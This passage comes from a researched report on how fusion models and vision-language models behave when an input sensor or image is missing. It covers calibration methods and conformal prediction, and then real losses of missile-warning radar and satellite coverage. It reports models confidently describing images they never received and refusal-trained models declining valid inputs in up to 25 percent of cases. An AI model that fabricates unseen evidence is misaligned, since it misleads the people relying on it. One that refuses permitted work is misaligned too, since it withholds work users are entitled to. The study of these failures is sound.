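Ahmed and colleagues add the missing cases to the training data. They show the model each question four times, with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The correct response to the last three is to decline to answer.

The tests covered ten open models, some trained several times from different random starting points. The models produced mirages for 45 to 88 percent of bad images before the training and 3 to 18 percent afterwards. The judge, GPT-5.5, received a description of the image the model was actually shown, so it did not penalise a model for correctly describing a wrong image. On an outside test, one model's rate also fell, from 38 to 5 percent.

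General refusal training did not have this effect. The models needed examples in which the question stayed the same and only the image changed. The equivalent for a fusion network would be to train it on the same infrared alarm paired with a working radar, a dead radar and a radar feed from the wrong time, and to give it a third possible output, such as "cannot confirm".

The trained models stopped producing mirages for black images. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Miah and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate detector that compares the image with the question. On one set of chest X-rays, it did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from a wrong one. A frozen radar frame poses much the same problem, because it is a real frame from the right sensor.

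The training also made models decline to answer on some valid images. Across four runs with the same base model that differed only in the random starting point, the rate ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent. A warning system that gave no verdict in a quarter of cases with every sensor working would be hard to use, and its developers could not assume that a second training run would behave like the first.

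### How far this applies to a sensor network

If a vision-language model describes a fracture in an X-ray it never received, anyone who knows that no X-ray was sent can see the mistake. A sensor classifier outputs only a number, so it may behave as if a radar track were present without ever reporting that it detected one.

A model that reports 98.9 percent with a dead radar may have formed something like a radar track from the infrared data, or the zeros that replaced the radar data may have shifted its features in a way that happened to raise the score. The output alone cannot show which happened. Comparing outputs with and without the radar data can at least measure how much the radar affects the verdict.

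Some causes of mirages may not exist in a sensor-fusion network. A question about "this chest X-ray" implies that an X-ray was provided, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with that premise. Infrared data don't imply that radar data were also provided. They still help predict what a radar would show, as a question helps predict its image. How strongly a fusion network would act on that prediction is unknown.

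The experiments would apply much more directly if a warning centre used a language model to summarise its sensors' reports. If the radar report didn't arrive but the template still listed it as attached, the model would be in almost the same position as Gemini 3 Pro in the medical experiment.

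## Does stated confidence fall when a sensor is lost, and can it be made to?

A sensor classifier's confidence is often the only part of its output that could show that a sensor is missing. In several experiments, models that lost an input stayed as confident as before or became more confident. Training can reduce this problem. A separate calibration step can also correct the stated uncertainty for each combination of working sensors, provided the system has data on which sensors are working.

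### A rule about confidence

An early study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, starts from the principle that a model's confidence should not rise when it loses a modality. The researchers gave a classifier all its modalities, removed one at random and compared its confidence before and after. They then removed another and compared again, until only one modality was left. The "violating ranking rate" is the share of comparisons in which confidence rose.

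The researchers tested two 2019 classifiers that can handle incomplete data. CPM-Nets works without filling the gaps, while MIWAE fills them first. The table shows the violating ranking rate before and after the researchers added a penalty to training.

| Dataset | CPM-Nets, without / with penalty | MIWAE, without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.4% / 12.6% | 39.2% / 8.4% |
| Faces | 39.2% / 15.1% | 20.5% / 14.5% |
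| Handwritten digits | 17.6% / 3.2% | 33.8% / 30.0% |
| Birds | 2.8% / 2.2% | 23.2% / 20.2% |
| Animals | 44.4% / 29.0% | 12.5% / 8.6% |

If S is a set of modalities and T a smaller set taken from it, the penalty is

max(0, Conf(T) − Conf(S))

If a model is 70 percent confident with two modalities and 85 percent confident with one, the penalty is 0.15. If it is 60 percent confident with one, the penalty is zero. The researchers also tried penalising the plain difference, Conf(T) − Conf(S), without setting negative values to zero. Training could then always reduce the penalty by lowering Conf(T), and the model ended up with extremely low confidence whenever a modality was missing.

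In the datasets with two modalities, confidence rose in some cases when the first modality was removed and in others when the second was removed. Giving one modality less weight in every case would therefore not have solved the problem.

The penalty lowered the violating ranking rate in all ten comparisons, but this mainly shows that training reduced the quantity the penalty targets. Accuracy is a more independent test. With complete data, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, although many of these gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. The benefit was clearer with noisy data. When the researchers added strong noise to one of the two modalities in the bird data, accuracy was 81.1 percent with the penalty and 71.2 percent without it.

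The datasets differ from a system with two kinds of sensor. In the animal data, both "modalities" are features that neural networks extracted from the same photographs, so removing one loses little information. The rate also counts a rise from 80.0 to 80.1 percent the same as one from 60 to 90 percent.

### When confidence ought to rise

The principle is also wrong in some individual cases. Suppose infrared data alone give a 90 percent probability of attack, which is odds of 9 to 1. A working radar then gives a reading that is six times as likely without an attack as with one. The odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and the probability to 60 percent. If the radar fails before giving that reading, 90 percent is the right answer. The model is more confident without the radar because it lacks the radar's evidence against an attack.

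Ma and colleagues defend their principle by noting that an extra modality can never reduce the mutual information between the data and the answer. But mutual information is an average over all cases, so the argument does not show that the principle holds in every case.

For an ideal model, the principle does hold on average. Marginalisation gives the probability of each answer without the radar as an average over the readings the radar might have given. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the largest average cannot exceed the average of the largest values:

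max p(y | x₁) ≤ Σ max p(y | x₁, x₂) × p(x₂ | x₁), summed over every possible x₂

Here each "max" picks the most probable answer y. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages of curved functions.

The earlier invented example shows how much the results can differ. The table gives the ideal model's confidence after an infrared alarm for each of the two infrared false-alarm probabilities used earlier.

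| Radar | False-alarm probability 1 in 1,000 | False-alarm probability 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Working, shows a track | 98.9% (attack) | 99.99% (attack) |
| Working, shows no track | 95.3% (no attack) | 83.2% (attack) |
| Working, average | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Dead | 50.5% (no attack) | 99.0% (attack) |

In the first column, losing the radar should lower average confidence from 97.0 to 50.5 percent. In the second, the average should not change, because "attack" is the more probable answer whatever the radar shows. A working radar would show no track after 5.9 percent of these alarms, and in those cases losing the radar should raise confidence from 83.2 to 99.0 percent.

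So a perfect model can have a violating ranking rate of 5.9 percent, and the rate could be far higher. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident with one sensor. Adding a second sensor lowers its confidence to 89.9 percent in 99 cases out of 100 and raises it to 99.9 percent in the remaining case. The average is still 90 percent, but removing the second sensor raises confidence in 99 percent of cases. The rate is therefore weak evidence about calibration unless one knows what a perfect model would have scored.

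Conflict between sensors can also be useful information. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared a fused model's confidence with that of separate outputs for each modality, using four datasets of videos that show actions such as eating and running. The fused confidence was sometimes lower than that of at least one single-modality output, and this happened 22 to 52 percent more often, depending on the dataset, when the fused answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that conflicting signals cause both the errors and the lower confidence. If so, the lower confidence is often correct, and raising it would hide a sign that the fused answer may be wrong.

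Liu and colleagues nevertheless get good results by training their model with almost the same penalty as Ma and colleagues. A network can reduce the penalty by raising its fused confidence or by lowering the confidence of the single-modality output. When the answer is wrong, raising the fused confidence increases the ordinary training loss. Across the four datasets, the penalty lowered average fused confidence in wrong answers by 4 to 17 percentage points and raised it slightly in right ones. No modality was missing in these tests, so they do not show how the model would behave after losing one.

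### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A better test is to remove a modality and check whether the model's confidence then matches its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers group the model's answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They average these gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

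In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied this test to LLaVA, a vision-language model. They asked it 4,500 questions about pictures, first with the picture and then with a detailed written description in its place. In a third test, they gave it a new picture that an image generator had made from the description.

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
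|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 88.3% | 8.8 points |
| Written description | 72.3% | 25.4 points |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 14.9 points |

Accuracy fell by 16 points without the original picture, but confidence apparently did not fall. The model was overconfident in most confidence bands. If it was overconfident in all of them, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 97 percent with the picture and 98 percent with the description.

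In the third row, the image generator worked only from the description, so it could not add facts about the original picture. Yet the generated picture recovered 12 of the 16 lost points and much of the lost calibration. Most of the damage therefore came from how the model handled an input without a picture, rather than from the lost information.

Learning to use pictures also made LLaVA less accurate and more overconfident than Vicuna, the language model it was built on, when both answered exam questions that need no picture. LLaVA was right 39.8 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 42.0 points. Vicuna was right 53.9 percent of the time, with an error of 20.1 points.

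Kim and colleagues then trained a small added network to produce picture-like features from the text of a question. This raised LLaVA's accuracy on the exam questions to 62.2 percent and cut its calibration error to 3.7 points. Like a filled-in radar track, these features cannot contain new evidence. The network had also been trained on 2,000 questions of the same kind, and the result is better than Vicuna's, so some of the gain probably comes from that training. Even so, the result shows that training on cases where an input is missing can bring confidence close to accuracy.

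Ma and colleagues' penalty looks weaker on this kind of test. In *SimMLM*, Li, Chen and Han (2025) applied it to a model that outlines brain tumours using up to four types of scan. They measured calibration for three tumour regions across all 15 combinations of scans. The penalty lowered the expected calibration error slightly for two regions and left it unchanged for the third. But calibration got worse for two regions on a stricter measure, which checks the probability of every class as well as the top one.

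| Training | Expected calibration error, three regions | Stricter measure, three regions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.34 / 3.86 / 3.98 | 13.40 / 11.01 / 7.11 |
| Ma and colleagues' penalty | 3.17 / 3.86 / 3.61 | 14.80 / 11.58 / 6.81 |
| Penalty on errors | 3.15 / 3.75 / 3.55 | 13.21 / 10.83 / 5.65 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, which compares the model's errors instead of its confidence and penalises the model if its error is larger with more scans than with fewer. This lowered both measures for all three regions. It makes sense that comparing errors works better, because errors are measured against the correct answer, while a model can be confident even when it is wrong.

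Even this second rule has exceptions. With the researchers' penalty in place, the outline of one tumour region was more accurate with fewer scans in 28 percent of comparisons, and the outlines of the other two regions were more accurate in 7 and 4 percent. The calibration errors in the table are averages over all 15 combinations, so the error could still be large when one particular scan is missing.

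### Evidence that counts for nothing

Some designs build the effect of a missing sensor into the output calculation. They follow Dempster's rule, a method for combining evidence from several sources that dates from the 1960s. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022) adapted it for neural networks, and Moayedikia uses it for missing modalities. It works as follows:

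1. Each modality's network gives every possible answer an amount of evidence, which is zero or more.
2. The probability of an answer is its evidence plus one, divided by the total evidence plus K, where K is the number of possible answers.
3. Vacuity, the measure of missing evidence, is K divided by the total evidence plus K. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.
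4. For each answer, the rule combines evidence a from one modality and b from another into a + b + ab/K.

An absent modality supplies zero evidence for every answer, so its evidence is vacuous, with a vacuity of 1. If b is zero, the combined evidence is a, so the absent modality has no effect.

For example, suppose the infrared network gives 8 units of evidence for "attack" and none for "no attack". The table shows the result for three states of the radar.

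| Radar | Radar evidence (attack / no attack) | Combined evidence | Probability of attack | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 90% | 0.20 |
| Agrees | 8 / 0 | 48 / 0 | 98% | 0.04 |
| Conflicts | 0 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 50% | 0.11 |

When the radar is missing, the probability stays at the 90 percent given by the infrared network alone. Vacuity, a measure of missing evidence, is higher than when both sensors agree, which distinguishes the two cases.

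The last row is more questionable. The two sensors contradict each other, yet vacuity is lower than with infrared alone because the total amount of evidence has grown. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) argues that uncertainty should depend on the quality of the sources and should not fall automatically as their number grows, especially when they conflict. It therefore proposes a different combination rule.

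In Moayedikia's full system, the absent modality may still have some influence. The rule also includes evidence from an output based on the merged features of all modalities. The merging stage receives zeros for the absent modality, which could affect that output.

Measured vacuity rose when useful inputs were missing. One test used AVMNIST, a dataset that pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. Average vacuity was 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with only the picture and 0.37 with only the sound. Another test used UR-FUNNY, in which a model has to tell from words, voice and face whether a speaker is being funny. Vacuity was at most 0.09 whenever the words were available, even without both voice and face, and about 0.19 whenever they were not.

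The absolute values are much harder to interpret. With all inputs, the model's vacuity, or stated uncertainty, was lower for humour (0.07 on UR-FUNNY) than for digits (0.19 on AVMNIST). Yet it was right only 61 percent of the time about humour, where guessing would give about 50, and 71 percent of the time about digits, where guessing would give 10. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), the training of such networks includes a stabilising term that in effect sets how much uncertainty they can express. Vacuity can therefore rank cases from more to less certain, but a value such as 0.2 has no fixed meaning, and an officer could not read it as a probability of error.

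### Sets of answers instead of one probability

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It leaves the model as it is and gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 percent. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
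2. Give each one a score for how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Put the scores in order and choose a threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, work out the score each possible answer would have if it were right. Keep every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

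Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and a model reading a digit gives "7" a probability of 70 percent, "1" 22 percent and "9" 5 percent. The scores are 0.30, 0.78 and 0.95, so the set contains "7" and "1". A larger set means the model is less certain.

If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of falling in the first 90 places. This guarantee holds even for a poor model with badly calibrated probabilities, although such a model will produce large sets.

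The argument no longer holds when a sensor is lost. If every sensor was working in the calibration cases, a case with a dead radar differs from them in kind, and its score is likely to be higher than theirs.

### A separate threshold for each mask

Moayedikia measured the effect on three datasets with a 90 percent coverage target. One system used a single threshold for all cases, while the other grouped the calibration cases by availability mask and set a threshold for each mask. The table shows coverage (the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer) and the average number of answers in a set.

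| Dataset (possible answers) | Single threshold: all inputs / some missing | Threshold per mask: all inputs / some missing | Average set size: single / per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST, digits (10) | 89.3% / 66.7% | 89.3% / 88.9% | 1.79 / 5.65 |
| CMU-MOSEI, sentiment (7) | 87.9% / 94.3% | 88.6% / 89.6% | 4.55 / 4.72 |
| UR-FUNNY, humour (2) | 90.2% / 95.1% | 90.7% / 90.1% | 1.83 / 1.72 |

On AVMNIST, the single threshold worked when both inputs were present, but a third of the prediction sets missed the right answer when one was absent. On the other two datasets, the sets contained the right answer more often than the target rate when an input was missing. This is plausible for a task with two possible answers, because if the model becomes less certain, both answers pass the threshold more often, and a set with both always contains the right one.

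Separate thresholds brought all the results close to 90 percent, but for AVMNIST they increased the average set from 1.79 to 5.65 of the ten digits. The larger sets reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately, but a set with more than half the digits is of little use to anyone who has to act on it.

The threshold in the AVMNIST test seems to have come mostly from complete cases, which fits the figures better than Moayedikia's explanation that a single threshold averages over different masks. Complete cases made up a third of the test, which puts overall prediction-set coverage at 74.2 percent. If the calibration cases had contained the same mixture as the test, a single threshold would have given about 90 percent overall, with some masks above that and others below. A developer who calibrates a system with every sensor working would make the same mistake.

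*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) isolates the effect of the threshold more cleanly. Azizi trained models to predict quantities such as apartment rents from tabular data, text and images. Each prediction was an interval intended to contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Azizi then replaced the text or image data with zeros, left the model unchanged, and compared intervals whose width was set using calibration cases with complete data with intervals whose width was set using cases with the same data missing.

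| Dataset and missing data | True value inside, complete calibration cases | True value inside, matching calibration cases | Change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rents, no text | 90.7% | 94.2% | +21% |
| Swiss rents, no images | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Swiss rents, neither | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |
| IMDB-WIKI (photographs of people), no text | 95.0% | 95.0% | +1% |
| IMDB-WIKI, no images | 75.9% | 95.3% | +123% |
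| IMDB-WIKI, neither | 75.8% | 95.3% | +125% |

The IMDB-WIKI rows show why reducing confidence by a fixed amount for every lost input would be wrong. The intervals hardly needed to change without the text, which contributed almost nothing, but had to become more than twice as wide without the images, which mattered a great deal. Matching calibration cases supplied the right correction in both situations, without information about which input was more useful.

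Azizi also tried a single threshold based on a mixture of incomplete cases. Without text, 99.8 percent of the IMDB-WIKI intervals then contained the true value, but they were twice as wide as necessary. Without images, only 93.4 percent contained it. Mixing the cases overstated the uncertainty of the easy predictions, made without text, and understated that of the hard ones, made without images.

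This changes only the stated uncertainty. The model receives the same zeros and gives the same estimate of the rent as before.

### What the guarantee requires

The system needs an accurate availability mask to choose the right threshold. If a radar feed froze and nobody noticed, the system would still use the threshold for two working sensors, and the 90 percent guarantee would no longer hold for its prediction sets.

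Each mask also needs enough calibration cases. A 95 percent target requires at least 19 per mask, because with fewer cases the required rank is higher than the number of scores. A 99 percent target requires at least 99, and a 99.9 percent target at least 999. Moayedikia recommends about 100 cases per mask for a stable threshold even at 90 percent. Two modalities have three masks, but five have 31, which would take about 3,100 cases at 100 per mask.

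The calibration cases must also resemble those the system will face in use. Azizi warns that if the reason for the missing data changes, the system needs new calibration cases. For example, engineers might calibrate a warning system with data from planned maintenance, when they switch off a radar on quiet days. If an enemy destroyed the radar, the mask would be the same, but the infrared data and the probability of attack could be very different.

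Statisticians have methods for some losses that are not random. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) first fill the gaps in the calibration cases with several plausible values. They then hide whatever is missing in the new case, and reweight the calibration cases to correct for differences from the new one. The method has a proven guarantee for general patterns of missing data but, like marginalisation, depends in practice on a good estimate of the missing data. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that prediction sets that meet the target exactly for every possible pattern of missing data can become too large to be informative.

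Missile warning would run into that difficulty early because it has only two possible answers. A set can contain "attack", "no attack" or both, and a set with both means "cannot tell". On UR-FUNNY, which also has two answers, the average set size was 1.72, so at least 72 percent of the sets contained both. If a warning system also gave both answers after losing its radar, it would report its uncertainty accurately, but the decision would depend on other evidence.

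A worse problem is that attacks are so rare that a system could meet a 90 percent target, or even a 99.9 percent one, by always giving the set "no attack" and never warning of anything. To prevent this, developers would have to set a separate threshold for attacks for each combination of working sensors. At a 99 percent target, that would take at least 99 examples of attacks with both sensors working, 99 with only infrared and 99 with only radar. Nearly all of these would have to be simulated, so the guarantee would apply to simulated attacks and might not hold for real ones.

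## How do missile-warning systems lose radar or infrared coverage, and how do they report it?

A country can lose an entire type of warning sensor even in peacetime. In February 2015, the physicist Pavel Podvig reported on his website, *Russian strategic nuclear forces*, that Russia had lost all its early-warning satellites. Russia launched the first replacement in November, so for at least nine months it had warning radars but no infrared satellites. More recently, drones and missiles have damaged both Russian and American radars. Any of these losses could leave a learned fusion model with a missing or degraded modality.

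### How many Russian satellites still work?

Russia has launched six of its replacement satellites, called Tundra, and the full system is supposed to have ten. Podvig uses public orbital data to estimate how many still work. He counted four in January 2024 and three in March 2025, when *Russian strategic nuclear forces* (2025) warned that three might not observe the northern hemisphere's launch areas very reliably. In December 2025, *Russian strategic nuclear forces* reported that perhaps only one was still working.

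The evidence for that last figure was indirect. A satellite slowly drifts out of its intended orbit, and its operators fire thrusters to put it back. Each correction changes the number of orbits the satellite completes per day, which outsiders can track. One satellite had made its last correction in March 2025 and another in July, and a third had missed a correction that Podvig expected in November.

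Within days, Podvig had doubts. Russia's older satellites detected missiles against the background of space, so they had to keep to precise orbits. Tundra satellites can apparently detect a missile against the Earth below, so a missed orbit correction is weaker evidence that a satellite has failed. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who tracks satellites, noted that the highest points of four Tundra orbits were still over nearly the same longitudes, while two older Tundras had clearly drifted away. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, found that all four had begun shifting west at the same time, around September 2025, which suggests a planned move. He also picked up normal radio activity.

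One of the four was Cosmos-2546, which Podvig had counted as no longer working since March. In Russian strategic nuclear forces (2026), he called the counterarguments fairly convincing but still thought the missing corrections could indicate a problem.

He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but by early December 2026 he had posted nothing more about the satellites. His *Early warning* status page on the site Russian strategic nuclear forces says that four may have been working in January. Four should be able to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten. Next Spaceflight, a launch calendar, lists the next Tundra launch only as "No Earlier Than 2026".

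The public evidence is therefore consistent with one to four working satellites. Russian officers should know the real number, because the satellites transmit to their command centres in real time. Outside analysts can only guess whether Moscow could check a false radar alarm against infrared data.

Podvig does not think the apparent losses are necessarily alarming, because Russia relies on its satellites less than the United States does. But Russia therefore relies more on radar, which makes damage to its radars more serious.

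### Ukrainian strikes on Russian radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked Russia's strategic early-warning radar sites at Armavir, east of Crimea, and Orsk, near Kazakhstan. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of Armavir's two radars. At Orsk, the images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

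Two years after the attack, the condition of the Armavir radars is still unclear. In August 2026, "Russian strategic nuclear forces" reported that the attack appeared to have damaged both radars and that nobody outside Russia knew whether they were working again, but Podvig's status page lists both as operational.

Ukrainian officials said that the radars at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces, drones and missiles. The nuclear policy expert James Acton disputed this. He calculated that, because of the curve of the Earth, the Armavir radar could detect drones and aircraft only in unlikely circumstances, though it could help detect ballistic missiles aimed at a narrow part of southern Ukraine that includes Crimea. He thought it even less plausible that the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan, helped Russia in the war.

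The United States told Kyiv it was concerned about the attacks. According to Liang, American officials feared Russia would interpret them as an attempt to weaken the warning system behind its nuclear forces. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response".

Russia's nuclear doctrine gives some reason for that fear. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, the conditions for nuclear use in the version issued later in 2024 include an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An early-warning radar could fit that description. They add that it is unclear whether the new wording has changed Russia's actual military plans.

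The attacks also show why a warning model would have difficulty interpreting a radar outage. An earlier invented example assumed that outages were ten times as likely during a nuclear attack as at other times, so an outage raised the probability of attack after an infrared alarm from 49.5 to 90.7 percent. Suppose radars are out 10 percent of the time during a nuclear attack and 1 percent of the time otherwise. If a conventional drone war raises the 1 percent to 5 percent, outages are only twice as likely during a nuclear attack as at other times, and the probability of attack after the alarm and outage falls to 66 percent. A model that still used the 1 percent figure would treat damage from a conventional drone as strong evidence of a nuclear attack.

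### Iranian strikes on radars in the Gulf region

Iran has attacked more radars than Ukraine has, but it claims more damage than independent evidence confirms. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at American bases the same day. One target was the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a large fixed radar with three antenna faces that together scan in every direction. Qatar bought it in a 2013 deal worth $1.1 billion.

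Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that day that they had "completely destroyed" the radar, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran claims it destroyed US missile tracking radar in Qatar* (2026). Satellite images confirm only damage to at least one face, with debris on the roof and water left by firefighters, according to TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call*. Photographs published in April show burnt wiring and components, but The Aviationist (2026) notes that they do not show whether part of the radar still works or whether engineers can repair it.

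LBCI's *Iran Guards say targeted US radar in UAE, Jordan, Qatar* (2026) reported that on 6 March the Guards also claimed to have destroyed radars in Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. These are AN/TPY-2s, a smaller, trailer-mounted type that guides interceptor missiles. In November the Guards claimed to have destroyed an American early-warning radar in Bahrain. Gulf Times' *Iran targets US radar system in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the American military denied this within hours.

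| Target | Iran's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AN/FPS-132, Qatar | Destroyed | Images show damage to at least one of three faces; nobody has confirmed whether it still works |
| AN/TPY-2, Jordan | Destroyed | Images show damage, and later reports also describe the radar as destroyed |
| AN/TPY-2s, United Arab Emirates | Destroyed | Images show strikes on two sites; the damage to the radars is unclear |
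| Early-warning radar, Bahrain (November) | Destroyed | The American military says it shot down two drones and reports no damage |

The Associated Press published the most detailed independent account in October. Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026), *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, used satellite images from several companies and interviewed four officials from the region. They found that by the end of August, more than 115 strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites. Iran focused first on early-warning systems and aircraft hangars, then on targets such as warehouses and troop housing. The reporters concluded that the Qatar radar was significantly damaged, but that it was unclear whether Iran had destroyed it.

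Even good images can leave it unclear whether a strike hit a radar or a satellite communications terminal, because both often stand inside the same sort of round white dome. Reo and colleagues write that in the first two days, Iran destroyed enclosures protecting radar systems at the American naval base in Bahrain, but TWZ reports that analysts who examined images of the base identified the damaged equipment as satellite communications terminals. Losing a communications terminal could have the same effect on a warning centre as losing a radar, because the centre cannot use a radar's data if it doesn't receive it.

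Iran probably chose these targets deliberately. Scanlon (2026) reports that Iran's missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 percent by late March, but that the remaining attacks concentrated on radars, communications and support aircraft. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research institute, told Scanlon that the pattern suggested something close to a deliberate doctrine. After hitting the radars, Iran successfully struck 18 sites more than 50 times in the first month. Wartime radar outages are therefore unlikely to be random.

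Large radars are also easy to disable. TWZ notes that an antenna can have only limited armour because it has to send and receive signals through whatever covers it. A small drone carrying as much explosive as a grenade could put a radar out of action for a long time, and replacing it would take years. The radar hit in Jordan was one of only 13 of its type in the US Army.

All these radars serve regional warning and missile defence. The American strategic radars, which watch for a nuclear attack on North America, are elsewhere, including in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, so Iran's strikes did not remove the radar half of dual phenomenology for such an attack. The strikes' effect on regional warning is uncertain, and TWZ could not confirm claims that damaged radars had delayed missile alerts. But the Qatar radar is closely related in design to the strategic radars,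 which presumably have the same physical weaknesses.

TWZ argues that the strikes strengthen the case for tracking missiles from space. More infrared satellites would reduce dependence on vulnerable ground sites, but they could not replace radar as an independent check, because they would still be infrared sensors.

### Natural noise and nuclear explosions

Natural conditions can degrade an undamaged sensor. SI 534-16, the 2011 American instruction that Hayes analyses, lists the aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise that can resemble a launch. The aurora is glowing, electrically charged gas high above the polar regions, and missiles flying between Russia and the United States would cross those regions. The gas can reflect radar pulses, and its glow adds to the background in an infrared sensor's view.

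Operators can make a system less sensitive to such noise, but it may then miss faint launches. The instruction says that the balance between detection and false reports can be adjusted, but that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

Nuclear explosions can blind radars more thoroughly. Glasstone and Dolan (1977) describe how in *Radio and Radar Effects*, a chapter of the American government's standard text on nuclear weapons. Radiation from the fireball and the radioactive debris ionizes the air, knocking electrons off atoms and molecules. A passing radar wave sets these free electrons moving. When they collide with air molecules, the wave loses energy and may become too weak to detect. The ionized air can also bend the wave, so that a target appears in the wrong place.

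The strength of the effect depends on the size of the explosion, the heights of the burst and the debris, and the radar's frequency. As a rough rule, the loss in decibels falls with the square of the frequency. The large American warning radars work at about 430 megahertz and the AN/TPY-2 at about 10 gigahertz, which is 23 times higher. The AN/TPY-2's loss in decibels would therefore be about 540 times smaller. Air that cut a large radar's signal to one ten-thousandth (a loss of 40 decibels) would weaken the AN/TPY-2's signal by less than 2 percent.

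The United States observed such effects in its high-altitude nuclear tests of 1958. After the Teak test, the air near the explosion absorbed signals for minutes, even at the ultra-high frequencies that the large warning radars use. The explosion also produced an artificial aurora.

The same explosion can interfere with infrared satellites. The fireball is extremely hot, and chemical reactions in the surrounding air keep giving off radiation after the first flash. Both raise the infrared background and can hide a missile's exhaust plume.

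Dual phenomenology works best when a problem affects only one sensor type, as sunlit clouds did in 1983, but a single nuclear explosion can degrade both radar and infrared sensors. A model trained to handle the loss of one sensor at a time would not be prepared for both degrading at once.

A nuclear explosion can also cut off data from sensors that still work. *Nuclear Blackout of Tactical Communications*, a US Army paper, explains that ionized air does not damage equipment but can stop radio links from working at critical times. A radar could therefore pass all its own tests while the warning centre received nothing from it.

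Satellites are also exposed to attack. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that the Soviet Union developed anti-satellite weapons to threaten the small number of American early-warning satellites. Both the Soviet Union and Russia regarded destroying American satellites as part of the opening phase of a nuclear war. In 2024, a Pentagon official said that Russia was developing the ability to put a nuclear weapon in space (Kristensen and colleagues). In April 2025, a Russian satellite that may be linked to this project seemed to be spinning out of control.

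The threat from such a weapon depends on the satellite's orbit. According to a report that SpaceNews describes, a high-altitude nuclear explosion could make parts of the Earth's radiation belts 1,000 to 10,000 times more intense. Most satellites below 2,000 kilometres would fail within weeks to months unless they had protection against this radiation. The six main SBIRS satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, so this effect would threaten them less than it would an unprotected network in low orbit.

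### Two standards of warning

SI 534-16 sets out how American operators should report launches and lost sensors. U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011, and the government released a partly blacked-out copy in 2018. Hayes warns that newer rules may have replaced it and that the equipment has probably changed, but thinks its main principles still apply.

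The instruction sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning supports the president's decisions about a nuclear attack and must be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theatre warning serves regional commanders, whose troops may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands, so it follows a policy called "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports.

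The same alarm can be good enough for one purpose but not for the other, as an invented example shows. In the earlier example, the infrared system raised an alarm in 98 percent of attacks and 0.1 percent of other cases, a likelihood ratio of 980. Suppose a theatre centre also reports weaker signals, so that it raises an alarm in 99.5 percent of attacks and 1 percent of other cases. The likelihood ratio then falls to 99.5.

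During a regional missile war, the odds of an attack before any alarm might be 1 to 10. The theatre alarm would multiply those odds by about 100, to about 10 to 1. That is a probability of 91 percent, easily enough to send soldiers to a shelter. If the odds of a nuclear attack on the United States were 1 to 1,000 before the alarm, the same alarm would raise the probability to only 9 percent.

SBIRS satellites supply both kinds of warning through partly shared ground stations. Hayes points out that a fault in the shared equipment could therefore affect both. The system also has much more to process during a war. American operators typically see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, but combatants in recent wars may have fired hundreds in a day. Hayes worries that errors about a regional event could spread quickly through such a centralized system.

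Hayes also criticises the demand for unambiguous strategic warning, because real information is normally degraded. However, the same instruction requires operators to report when their sensors can observe less than they should.

### Red, yellow and green ratings

For strategic warning, SI 534-16 rates infrared and radar separately. The organisation that manages each sensor type works out how much of a defined threat area it can observe and assigns a colour:

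| Rating | Share of the threat area observed |
|---|---|
| Green | 75 percent or more |
| Yellow | 25 to 74.9 percent |
| Red | Less than 25 percent |

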